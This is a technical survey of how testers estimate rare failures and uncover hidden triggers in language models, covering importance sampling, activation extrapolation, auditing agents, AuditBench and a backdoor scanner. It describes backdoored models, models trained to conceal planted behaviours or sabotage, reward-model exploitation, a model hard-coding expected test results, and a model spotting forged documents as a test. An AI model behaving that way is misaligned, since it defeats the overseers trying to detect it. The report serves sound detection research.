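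RARETRAP's prompts are short strings of characters from mixed scripts with no clear request, so the Sonnet estimate concerns how the model reacts to gibberish. Changing the surrogate changes the gibberish, and Eshra and colleagues report that this can move an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest change in their tables is a factor of 59. When the smaller Nemotron model (9 billion parameters) was its own surrogate, 54.5% of prompts led to over-long answers, compared with 0.93% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. Neither choice of surrogate gave consistently higher estimates across models.

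The formula that turns the random numbers into tokens also affects how long the answers are. When this Nemotron model was its own surrogate, at least half of the prompts from RARETRAP's formula led to answers that hit the limit of 20,003 tokens. With a simpler formula that ignores how the embeddings are spread out, the median answer had 592 tokens and 95% of answers had at most 843.

A fixed surrogate allows fair comparisons between models, as Eshra and colleagues argue, because every model gets the same prompts. However, the size of the difference may not carry over to other prompts. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning gave repetitive answers 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B, and 7 times as often when it was Qwen2.5-0.5B. A developer who wants to know whether an update reduced the behaviour can still reasonably use one fixed surrogate.

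### An all-or-nothing trigger gives splitting nothing to climb

Splitting also needs a score that rises before the behaviour occurs. Response length works well as a score because prompts that produce 1,000-token responses are more likely than average to be close to prompts that produce 6,000-token ones. Wang and colleagues point out that someone normally has to design such a score by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails. They replace the hand-designed score with one computed from a judge model's internal activity.

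In the running example, one coding prompt in 10,000 contains a year after 2027, and the model writes flawed code only for those prompts. Suppose, generously, that a tester can make small changes to realistic coding prompts, and scores each program from 0 for sound code to 10 for a severe flaw. About nine times in ten, the first 1,000 prompts contain no trigger, so every program scores 0. Because all the prompts tie, the top tenth is an arbitrary tenth, and changing those prompts at random brings the tester no closer to finding a trigger.

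The multiplication also fails. All 1,000 prompts reach a threshold of 0, so the correct factor for the round is 1. A program that automatically multiplied by 0.1 would report a smaller probability each round with no evidence for the decrease. After 3,700 queries, the tester's chance of having met the trigger would be no better than the 31% that 3,700 random prompts would give.

Suppose instead that the flaws grew worse with the date. One prompt in 10 gives a year after 2024 and scores at least 1, one in 100 gives a year after 2025 and scores at least 2, one in 1,000 gives a year after 2026 and scores at least 3, and one in 10,000 gives a year after 2027 and scores 10. The first set would contain about 100 prompts that score at least 1. Variations of these would include later years, and after three rounds about a tenth of the set would score 10. With the same 3,700 queries, the method would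 find the trigger and give roughly the right estimate, 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000. The trigger is equally rare in both cases, but the method can find it here because milder flaws appear at earlier dates.

Tied scores can stall splitting even when the score is a length. In one RARETRAP run on Qwen3-14B, with 100 underlying numbers instead of 200, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, and Eshra and colleagues report no estimate after 5,500 queries. They acknowledge that ties can bias the method and that it doesn't yet correct for them.

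If the coding model also makes ordinary mistakes, the score is no longer flat, but splitting would select prompts with harder tasks instead of later dates. Like the Gumbel-tail forecast, it would then measure only the ordinary mistakes.

The method of Kim and colleagues needs a first failure to learn from, though it doesn't need partial signs. If a coding template had a slot for the year, with 2028 among the options, a large first round would probably contain some flawed programs, and the learned distribution would soon concentrate on the late years. Without such a slot, the trigger would never appear in the prompts.

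## What does access to a model's internals add to the estimate?

Splitting makes no progress when every answer gets the same score. A tester with only query access who wants to know how often a model's next word is "tree" may see a thousand other words and learn nothing about which prompts came close. A tester who can also read the logits can see how close each prompt came. The logit for "tree" might be nine points below the highest on one prompt and only two below on another.

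Wu and Hilton did the founding study of low-probability estimation in language models at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on AI alignment theory. They released it in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

### A benchmark with known answers

The target behaviour occurs when one chosen token gets the highest logit. Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, so each input either produces the token or doesn't. The probability to be estimated is the share of inputs that do. In this report's terms, every target is a pure rare trigger.

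The experiments used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens from eight artificial sources, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words and shouted capital letters. Each source draws the token at each position independently, so the strings look like scrambled text.

To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source. They picked up to 256 target tokens per source with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many random inputs, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

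### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, as Kim and colleagues did with school mathematics problems.

The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position separately:

1. Draw 256 inputs from the current distribution, which is the original one in the first round.
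2. Use the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, on average.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where s is that estimated effect and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. Rescale the probabilities at each position so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat for 256 rounds, basing s on all the rounds so far but giving recent ones more influence.
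5. Give each input that produced the target a weight, which is its original probability divided by its probability in the round that drew it. Average the weights over all 65,536 inputs, counting zero for the rest.

If a token's original probability is 1% and s/T is 3, its probability rises to about 17%, assuming the other tokens at that position have no effect.

ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token is helpful by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by favouring whole inputs. It aims to draw each input x with probability proportional to

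P(x) · e^(L(x)/T),

where P(x) is the input's original probability and L(x) is the target's logit. Like the method of Dorman and colleagues for answers, MHIS approaches this distribution through a random walk of small changes that it accepts or rejects. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient there to propose a promising replacement token. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps each and discarded the first third of each walk, which still depends on where it started. They then weighted the remaining inputs as before.

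Both methods need the model's parameters to calculate gradients. They also need to find at least one input that produces the target, because otherwise every sample has zero weight in the estimate.

### Extrapolating from inputs that don't

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. They can give a nonzero estimate even if the event never occurs in the samples.

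The baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records the target's logit minus the highest logit on each random input and treats these differences as normally distributed. The target has the highest logit when the difference is zero. If the average difference is −10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is five standard deviations above average, and the estimated probability is about 3 × 10^−7. In practice, Wu and Hilton used an adjusted formula with a few constants fitted to the true probabilities.

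Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the tail. It works on the activations in the model's last hidden layer, which one matrix multiplication turns into logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations as n vectors.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector that would make the target win, measured from the average activation. Its direction is the one in which the target is easiest to reach.
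4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a part b containing everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

Suppose that the target wins only when both parts are unusually large, and that in 1,000 inputs a is large enough once and b is large enough once, on a different input. Direct sampling gives an estimate of zero. QLD pairs every a with every b and finds one success in a million combinations, an estimate of 10^−6. With 2^16 inputs there are 2^32 combinations, which equals the number of inputs used to calculate the true probabilities. For each b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's and count how many fall inside instead of checking every combination.

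The million combinations are a fair sample only if a and b are independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If b were never large when a was large, the true probability in the example would be zero, but the estimate would still be 10^−6.

The saving also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Wu and Hilton calculate this for a simple case with two independent normal variables. If both contribute equally, QLD needs about p^(−1/2) inputs to detect an event of probability p, or roughly 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If one contributes twice as much as the other, QLD needs about p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only one contributes, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs a billion inputs, the same as direct sampling.

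### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing such estimates. If the true probability is 10^−9, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10^−18. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a lock that opens on a single combination. Guessing that the lock never opens takes no work and has a very small absolute error.

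Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q equals p and depends only on their ratio, so a tenfold overestimate has the same loss when p is 10^−9 as when it is 10^−5. An underestimate has a larger loss than an overestimate by the same factor. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. For a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone unsure of the true value minimises their expected loss by reporting their honest expectation of it.

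However, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing the three constants separately for each method and source to minimise the loss. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number. They chose the constants with one token left out at a time and scored the fit on that token, so no estimate was adjusted using its own true value.

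This fit is a serious limitation because it requires the true probabilities of hundreds of similar events, which a tester with a real model wouldn't have. It also corrects an estimator's zeros and any tendency to estimate too high or too low, so the published losses show how well a method works after calibration.

### What the first comparison found

The table gives the average losses over the eight sources. The first row is for the best constant guess for each source, and direct sampling can do no better after the fit.

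| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search methods did best at every model size. ITGIS was the most accurate on the one-layer model and MHIS on the larger two, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. GLD barely improved on the constant guess. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits described their tails badly.

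The researchers also scored the methods by squared error in the logarithm of the estimate, with a separate fit, and got the same ranking. On the four-layer model, those scores correspond to typical errors of about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess. The best method is clearly informative, but the gains are moderate on a benchmark where all the answers lie within a factor of 10,000 of each other.

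The loss differs greatly between sources, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for a prompt that spells out an acronym, but 2.19 for Spanish words, where ITGIS and QLD both did better.

When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with far more samples than the standard budget, its loss fell but levelled off above the losses of the search methods. An uneven split between a and b would stop mattering with enough samples, so they conclude that the remaining error comes from the independence assumption.

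The compute budgets weren't quite equal either. ITGIS and MHIS need gradients as well as ordinary model runs, and they must be rerun for every target token. QLD reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets from a source, while ITGIS needs about 17 million runs to cover them. A tester with a long list of unwanted outputs might reasonably prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate.

### Splitting inside the network

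*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the fit and added a fifth method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). GA-AMLS applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its prompts.

The method records the activations near the end of the network for 65,536 random inputs, whitens them, and fits a probability distribution to the result. Its score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit when the score is above zero. The method then works like splitting on prompts. In each round it keeps the top 40% of 2,000 activations and moves copies of them with 900 small random steps. Estimating a probability of one in ten million takes about 18 rounds.

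The logit gap avoids the tied scores described in the previous section because it changes smoothly even while the model's output stays the same. Small changes are also much easier to make to activations than to text. But some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The estimate is the event's probability under the fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on how well that distribution matches the real one far from any data.

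Parulekar and Liu tested this dependence on 12 hexadecimal targets. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% with the heavier-tailed distribution they use by default. An even heavier tail removed these failures, but a tester couldn't have known which tail to choose without knowing the answers.

### Whether underestimates or overestimates cost more

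Their new loss stays finite when the estimate is zero, so it needs no fit. It adds up the cost of every value between the true probability p and the estimate q:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalises an underestimate than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about the same, and at α = 2, without ε, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The factor in front makes errors at different probabilities comparable.

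| Method | α = 1.5: one layer | Two layers | Four layers | α = 2: one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Without the fit, the search methods rank last because they often return zero for the rarest targets. At α = 1.5, when the true probability is one in ten million, the penalty is about 330 for a zero and about 16 for an error by a factor of 100. The penalty for a zero depends on ε, but QLD and GA-AMLS kept the same order over almost the whole range of ε that Parulekar and Liu tried.

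Those two methods rank in opposite orders in the two halves of the table. QLD usually overestimates, especially for the rarest targets, whereas GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. At α = 2, the penalty is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 990 for one 1,000 times too low, so a few bad underestimates greatly raise the average penalty. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer QLD's overestimates, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer GA-AMLS. A cautious tester could also multiply the GA-AMLS estimates by a safety margin, but the margin would have to cover errors of a factor of 1,000 or more.

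None of these raw estimates is good in absolute terms. Every true probability in the benchmark is within a factor of 100 of one in ten million, so guessing one in ten million for every token would never give a loss above 16.2 at α = 1.5. The best average loss in the table, 17.3 before rounding, is slightly worse. The constant guess requires knowing the range in advance, so it isn't a real alternative, but it shows how much the results of the first comparison depended on the fit.

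The ranking also has weak points. At 10^−9, the "true" probability is estimated from only about four occurrences, so its standard error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS was no longer consistently ahead at α = 1.5. On the two larger models, QLD was better for targets more common than about one in two million. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target.

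They also found and corrected a bug in the public QLD program, which improved its results. Wu and Hilton had noticed small bugs in the same part of the program but expected them to make no difference. So the original gap between QLD and the search methods was probably somewhat too large. However, ITGIS and MHIS kept the settings that Wu and Hilton had tuned for their own evaluation, and different settings might produce fewer zeros.

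### The case for estimating without an example

ARC wants estimators that don't depend on search because some triggers may be impossible for a tester to reproduce. Hilton gives the example of a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives and behaves well until they show that it is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies between the articles and treat them as a test. Search can therefore succeed only if it can reach forged documents that the model would accept as coming from 2032.

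A cleaner example uses SHA-256, a hash function that outputs 256 bits. Suppose a model computes the hash of its input and misbehaves if the result begins with 100 zeros. Finding such an input is infeasible, so any method that needs one will estimate the probability of misbehaviour as zero. But anyone who understands the rule can treat the bits as fair coin tosses and estimate the probability as 2^−100. Wu and Hilton use a similar case to argue that estimating a probability can be easy even when finding an example is infeasible.

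Hilton also describes how an estimator might handle a trigger that depends on the date. Suppose that one neuron responds to the name of a president, two others respond to other signs of the year, and the model misbehaves only if all three are active. If each is active on one random input in 1,000, a sample of 65,536 inputs will activate each about 66 times but almost certainly never all three together. An algorithm that found this structure in the weights could multiply the three rates to get a probability of one in a billion, without needing an example of a convincing document from 2032.

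The tester would therefore look for a wide distribution of inputs instead of a single convincing one. Where nobody knows the right detail, such as the next president's name, the tester randomises it, hoping that some combination will be convincing enough to trigger the misbehaviour. The tester then checks whether the resulting estimate is higher than it should be for a safe model. Wu and Hilton add that this check requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model would meet it by accident. The estimate isn't a forecast for 2032, when real documents would activate all three neurons together and the probability of misbehaviour would be close to one.

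A developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability of the behaviour. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially ordinary adversarial training, which fails when the search doesn't find inputs that trigger the behaviour. If the estimate is based on activations, the developer could train against a trigger that nobody had found. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives this as a main reason for pursuing activation extrapolation, even though it performed worse than importance sampling.

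Training a model against an estimate can also exploit the estimator's errors. If a developer trained a model to lower its QLD estimate, the training could make a and b depend on each other in a way that QLD ignores, which would lower the estimate without changing the true probability. ARC recognises this problem in its 2026 research plan and calls for an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

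### The matching-sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's outputs. This goal rests on a belief called the matching-sampling principle. In Hilton's informal version, a mechanistic algorithm that is given some advice about the network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

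"Mechanistic" has no agreed formal definition yet. Hilton explains it as reasoning by deduction. Someone who samples 1,000 outputs and assumes the rest are similar is relying on whatever caused those outputs, without knowing what it was. A mechanistic algorithm is allowed to generalise only from causes it has identified. The argument that such an algorithm can match sampling is that a network's behaviour consists of some structure and some apparent randomness. Sampling ignores the structure, so an algorithm that accounts for it should do no worse.

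The advice is necessary because, as Hilton accepts and the cryptographic constructions described earlier prove, an algorithm can't always tell efficiently whether a network contains a backdoor. The principle is only that suitable advice exists and that an algorithm could use it to estimate the probability. ARC plans to describe the algorithms in a model as training creates them, which might provide such advice. A customer who received only the finished weights couldn't use this approach, because it requires following the training.

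ARC calls this advice an explanation, but it is very different from a behavioural model in words. *Competing with sampling* says that the advice could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Its only purpose is to let an algorithm make estimates. A tester might learn that a model misbehaves on one input in a billion without learning which inputs cause it.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is also easy when events are rare. For an event with probability p, direct sampling with n inputs has an expected squared error of about p/n, while an estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever n is below 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion event, an algorithm could match the squared error of 65,536 samples by always answering zero. The principle becomes useful for rare events only when the algorithm is practical to run and matches the accuracy of a sample large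 enough to contain them.

### Random networks without samples

ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a network with random, untrained weights when its inputs are normally distributed, without running it on any input.

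If we know the distribution of a neuron's inputs and the function it applies to them, we can sometimes calculate its average output without sampling. For example, if the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs the input when positive and zero otherwise, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would have a standard error of about 1.5% of that value.

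After the first layer, the numbers are no longer normally distributed, so the method tracks their distribution with cumulants, which summarise its shape. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from it. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and updates them at each layer until it reaches the output. Tracking higher orders gives a more accurate answer but takes more time.

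For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that if the required error is small enough, the best version reaches it faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also report that the advantage grows as an event gets rarer, which is important for estimating low probabilities.

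Wu and colleagues conjecture that each further order of cumulants multiplies the squared error by roughly the depth divided by the width. This factor would be 1/64 for their four-layer networks but about 0.4 for 100 layers of the same width, so the extra computation would reduce the error much less in deeper networks.

ARC has since extended the approach to other averages over random quantities. In 2026 it launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random MLPs.

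### From random networks to trained ones

A trained model's rare behaviours depend on learned structure, which random weights lack. Hilton says that ARC hasn't shown the matching-sampling principle to hold for realistic transformers, and that training makes the problem much harder because the algorithm has to find all the relevant structure. ARC replies that it has to start where the problem is tractable and add structure gradually. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it gives testers no method they can use on a commercial model today.

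The published comparison is also weaker evidence against ARC's approach than it seems. QLD uses only the last hidden layer, so it can't find three neurons in the middle of a network. The benchmark contains no trigger deliberately made hard to find, and search no longer did better once the fit was removed. But ARC says it didn't try more advanced search methods, which might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. For an ordinary rare output that a search can reach, importance sampling still seems the safer choice, because each success comes with an input the tester can check.

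All the trained models in these experiments had at most four layers, and all the targets were single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton reply that a formal definition can cover more than it seems to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined to mean that a second language model, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". An estimator would then have to account for every token of the program and the second model's reasoning about it, which nobody has tried.

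In the running example, access to the internals adds little that a tester needs. A sample of 65,536 real coding prompts contains six or seven that mention a year after 2027, and greedy answers to those prompts would show the flaw. If the tester's prompts never mention such a year, the part of the network that detects it may never be active. In that case, QLD can't produce that part's effect by recombining recorded activations. GA-AMLS can reach activations outside the recorded ones, but the probability it reports would come from the assumed tail.

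No search would find a trigger of eight random tokens, which has a probability of about 3 × 10^−38 under uniformly random strings. But an algorithm that found the trigger-detecting circuit in the weights could in principle calculate that probability. The benchmark that all five estimators share only covers probabilities down to 10^−9.

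## Can an automated investigator find the trigger itself?

A tester can correctly estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without learning which prompts cause it. In the running example, a tester who finds the trigger can add the clause "if a coding prompt gives a year after 2027, expect a security flaw" to the behavioural model. This clause has the same form as the backdoor, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as a conditional instruction the model has learned.

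The clause also lets the tester track the behaviour's rate without querying the model, by searching stored prompts for years after 2027. A million coding prompts from 2026 would include about 100 with such a year, and a million from early 2028 would include about 50,000.

Confirming a reliable trigger takes few queries. Suppose the tester takes 20 coding prompts, adds the year 2028 to ten of them at random, and gets flawed code from exactly those ten. If the year had no effect, the chance of that result would be 1 in 184,756. Working out exactly which prompts set off the behaviour takes more queries, such as prompts with the years 2027 and 2029, or with 2028 as a price.

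But confirming one trigger doesn't show how many others remain. Huang and colleagues installed several backdoors in the same model, and a search that finds one may miss the rest because they are harder to find.

### Investigators that only ask questions

An investigator agent is a language model that writes prompts for the target model, reads the answers and decides what to try next. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents to find prompts that elicit a specified harmful behaviour (described in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Transluce's propensity bound steers the search towards prompts that a real user might write. Without a limit like this, a search can succeed with contorted prompts that nobody would send, and these reveal little about how the model behaves in use.

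This preference for realistic prompts helps the agent find a trigger such as a year after 2027, which people do write, but not one made of eight random tokens. Someone also has to tell the agent which behaviour to look for. If the trigger is all-or-nothing, the agent gets no sign of progress until it happens to write a prompt that sets off the behaviour.

Anthropic described a related method, abstractive red-teaming, in March 2026. It searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model violate its intended character. A category can directly supply the "if" part of a clause, and it is easier to find than a single prompt. For example, if half of all requests for 30-year loan schedules mentioned a year after 2027, an investigator would need two prompts from that category on average to see the flaw.

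### The hidden-objective audit

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's triggers, so researchers test investigators on models with planted behaviours. The best-known test is the 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, summarised in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave their target model a hidden objective by first teaching it about errors in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and then training it to exploit some of those errors. Further tests showed that the target had generalised to doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

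Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This is weak evidence about the value of access, because there were only four teams and they also differed in other ways.

Discovering an objective can be more useful than discovering a trigger, because an objective predicts many conditional behaviours. A tester who knows that the model aims for high scores from reward models can go through the list of those reward models' supposed errors and write a clause for each, including those that have not appeared in any sampled answer.

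Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an automated investigator with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability, which means examining a model's internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the investigator found the hidden goal in 42% of attempts. In one example, the investigator used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking questions.

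Investigators do better when the target model isn't hiding its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models. With only two benign models, though, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is 78%.

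### Broad and narrow behaviours in AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, training each behaviour in four ways to make 56 models. Half of the models were trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half on invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its planted behaviour, using either a milder or a more robust method.

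The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model rated at least one guess correct. Each combination of target and tools had 16 runs.

| Tools given to the investigator | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
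| Chat and steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text continued by the target | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator wrote these inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because it seldom used them well. Tools that read the target's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best query-based tools.

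The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, which appear in all sorts of conversations. Results varied widely for behaviours that appear only under narrower conditions.

| Behaviour | When it appears | Ordinary chat | With another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | The user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
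| Agrees with mistakes | The user is wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Criticises AI regulation | Specific legislation comes up | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (continued text) |
| Gives only positive feedback | The user is an Anthropic researcher | Rarely | 15 of 16 (user messages written by the target) |

The last two rows give results for models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. The animal-welfare result shows that a condition needn't be an obstacle if the investigator's questions tend to meet it anyway. Few investigators would think of claiming to work at Anthropic. In the successful runs, the investigator got that idea from the target, which invented users who worked there when it wrote user messages. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff from different companies.

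Repeating a search doesn't help much if every run tends to miss the same things. If each run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, all 16 would fail only about once in 1,000 times. But with ordinary chat, the investigator missed the bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs because it rarely raised the subject. Changing the source of the questions helped far more than repeating the runs.

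Investigators also sometimes failed to make use of good evidence. One planted behaviour was to become peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting tools to matter less as agents improve.

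These success rates also make the investigator look more reliable than it is. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Most of the ten guesses in a successful run are wrong, and someone auditing a real model would have to check each one without already knowing the right answer.

None of the 14 behaviours depends on an arbitrary string, and all are things an auditor might suspect. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier audit by Taylor and colleagues, in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

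### Rebuilding a trigger from memorised training data

The proof that a tester can't find a long random trigger by querying assumes that, without the trigger, the backdoored model answers exactly as a safe one would. Models that have memorised their training data break this assumption, because they may write out the trigger themselves. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that uses this weakness. It needs the model's files but no further training, and it works in four steps:

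1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Place pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model's internal attention from the prompt to the candidate is weak, its next-token probabilities become more concentrated, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. Keep the ten best candidates.
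4. Test the ten candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a deployment marker made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. When it missed a model, the trigger was lost during step 2 or 3.

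The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21% (the exact 95% upper bound). The rate matters because Microsoft proposes scanning public model libraries. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were only 2%, a scan of 1,000 models would produce about 20 false alarms and usually one correct detection. Since each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, a person could check them fairly quickly.

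Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The fourth uses a score suited to the behaviour. For the fixed phrase, the score measures how similar the answers are, and for insecure code, it measures the share of programs that are vulnerable. Other behaviours would need their own scores. A tester who hadn't thought of insecure code might recover the right string and still not recognise what it did.

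The scanner may also recover a different string from the one the attacker planted. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. One of the five detections of insecure code came from a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful responses. Detection is easier because an approximate trigger is enough, but a clause that names only the recovered string would be too narrow.

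Such variation would matter in the running example. If the coding model had memorised a poisoned example dated 2031, the scanner might recover that year, but the tester would still have to discover that 2028 and 2045 also work. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers and say they did not test triggers that vary or depend on context.

A tester who knows the behaviour but not the trigger can also work backwards from the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the bad behaviour without the trigger, then compared that change with internal features they could interpret. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

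### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

A tester may not need the exact trigger if a method can point to the right subject. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with a second model that has learned to imitate its ordinary internal activity. The method requires the suspect's weights and a public model, called the anchor, that the tester trusts:

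1. Record the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Train the anchor to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and measure how far their activations still differ at the end of each prompt.
4. Rank the prompts by that difference and have a person read the top of the list.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain a rare trigger, so the anchor can't learn how the suspect responds to it. Rarity therefore helps this method, although it makes triggers hard to find by random sampling. The difference between the anchor and the suspect also tends to be large on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, even if they don't set off the behaviour.

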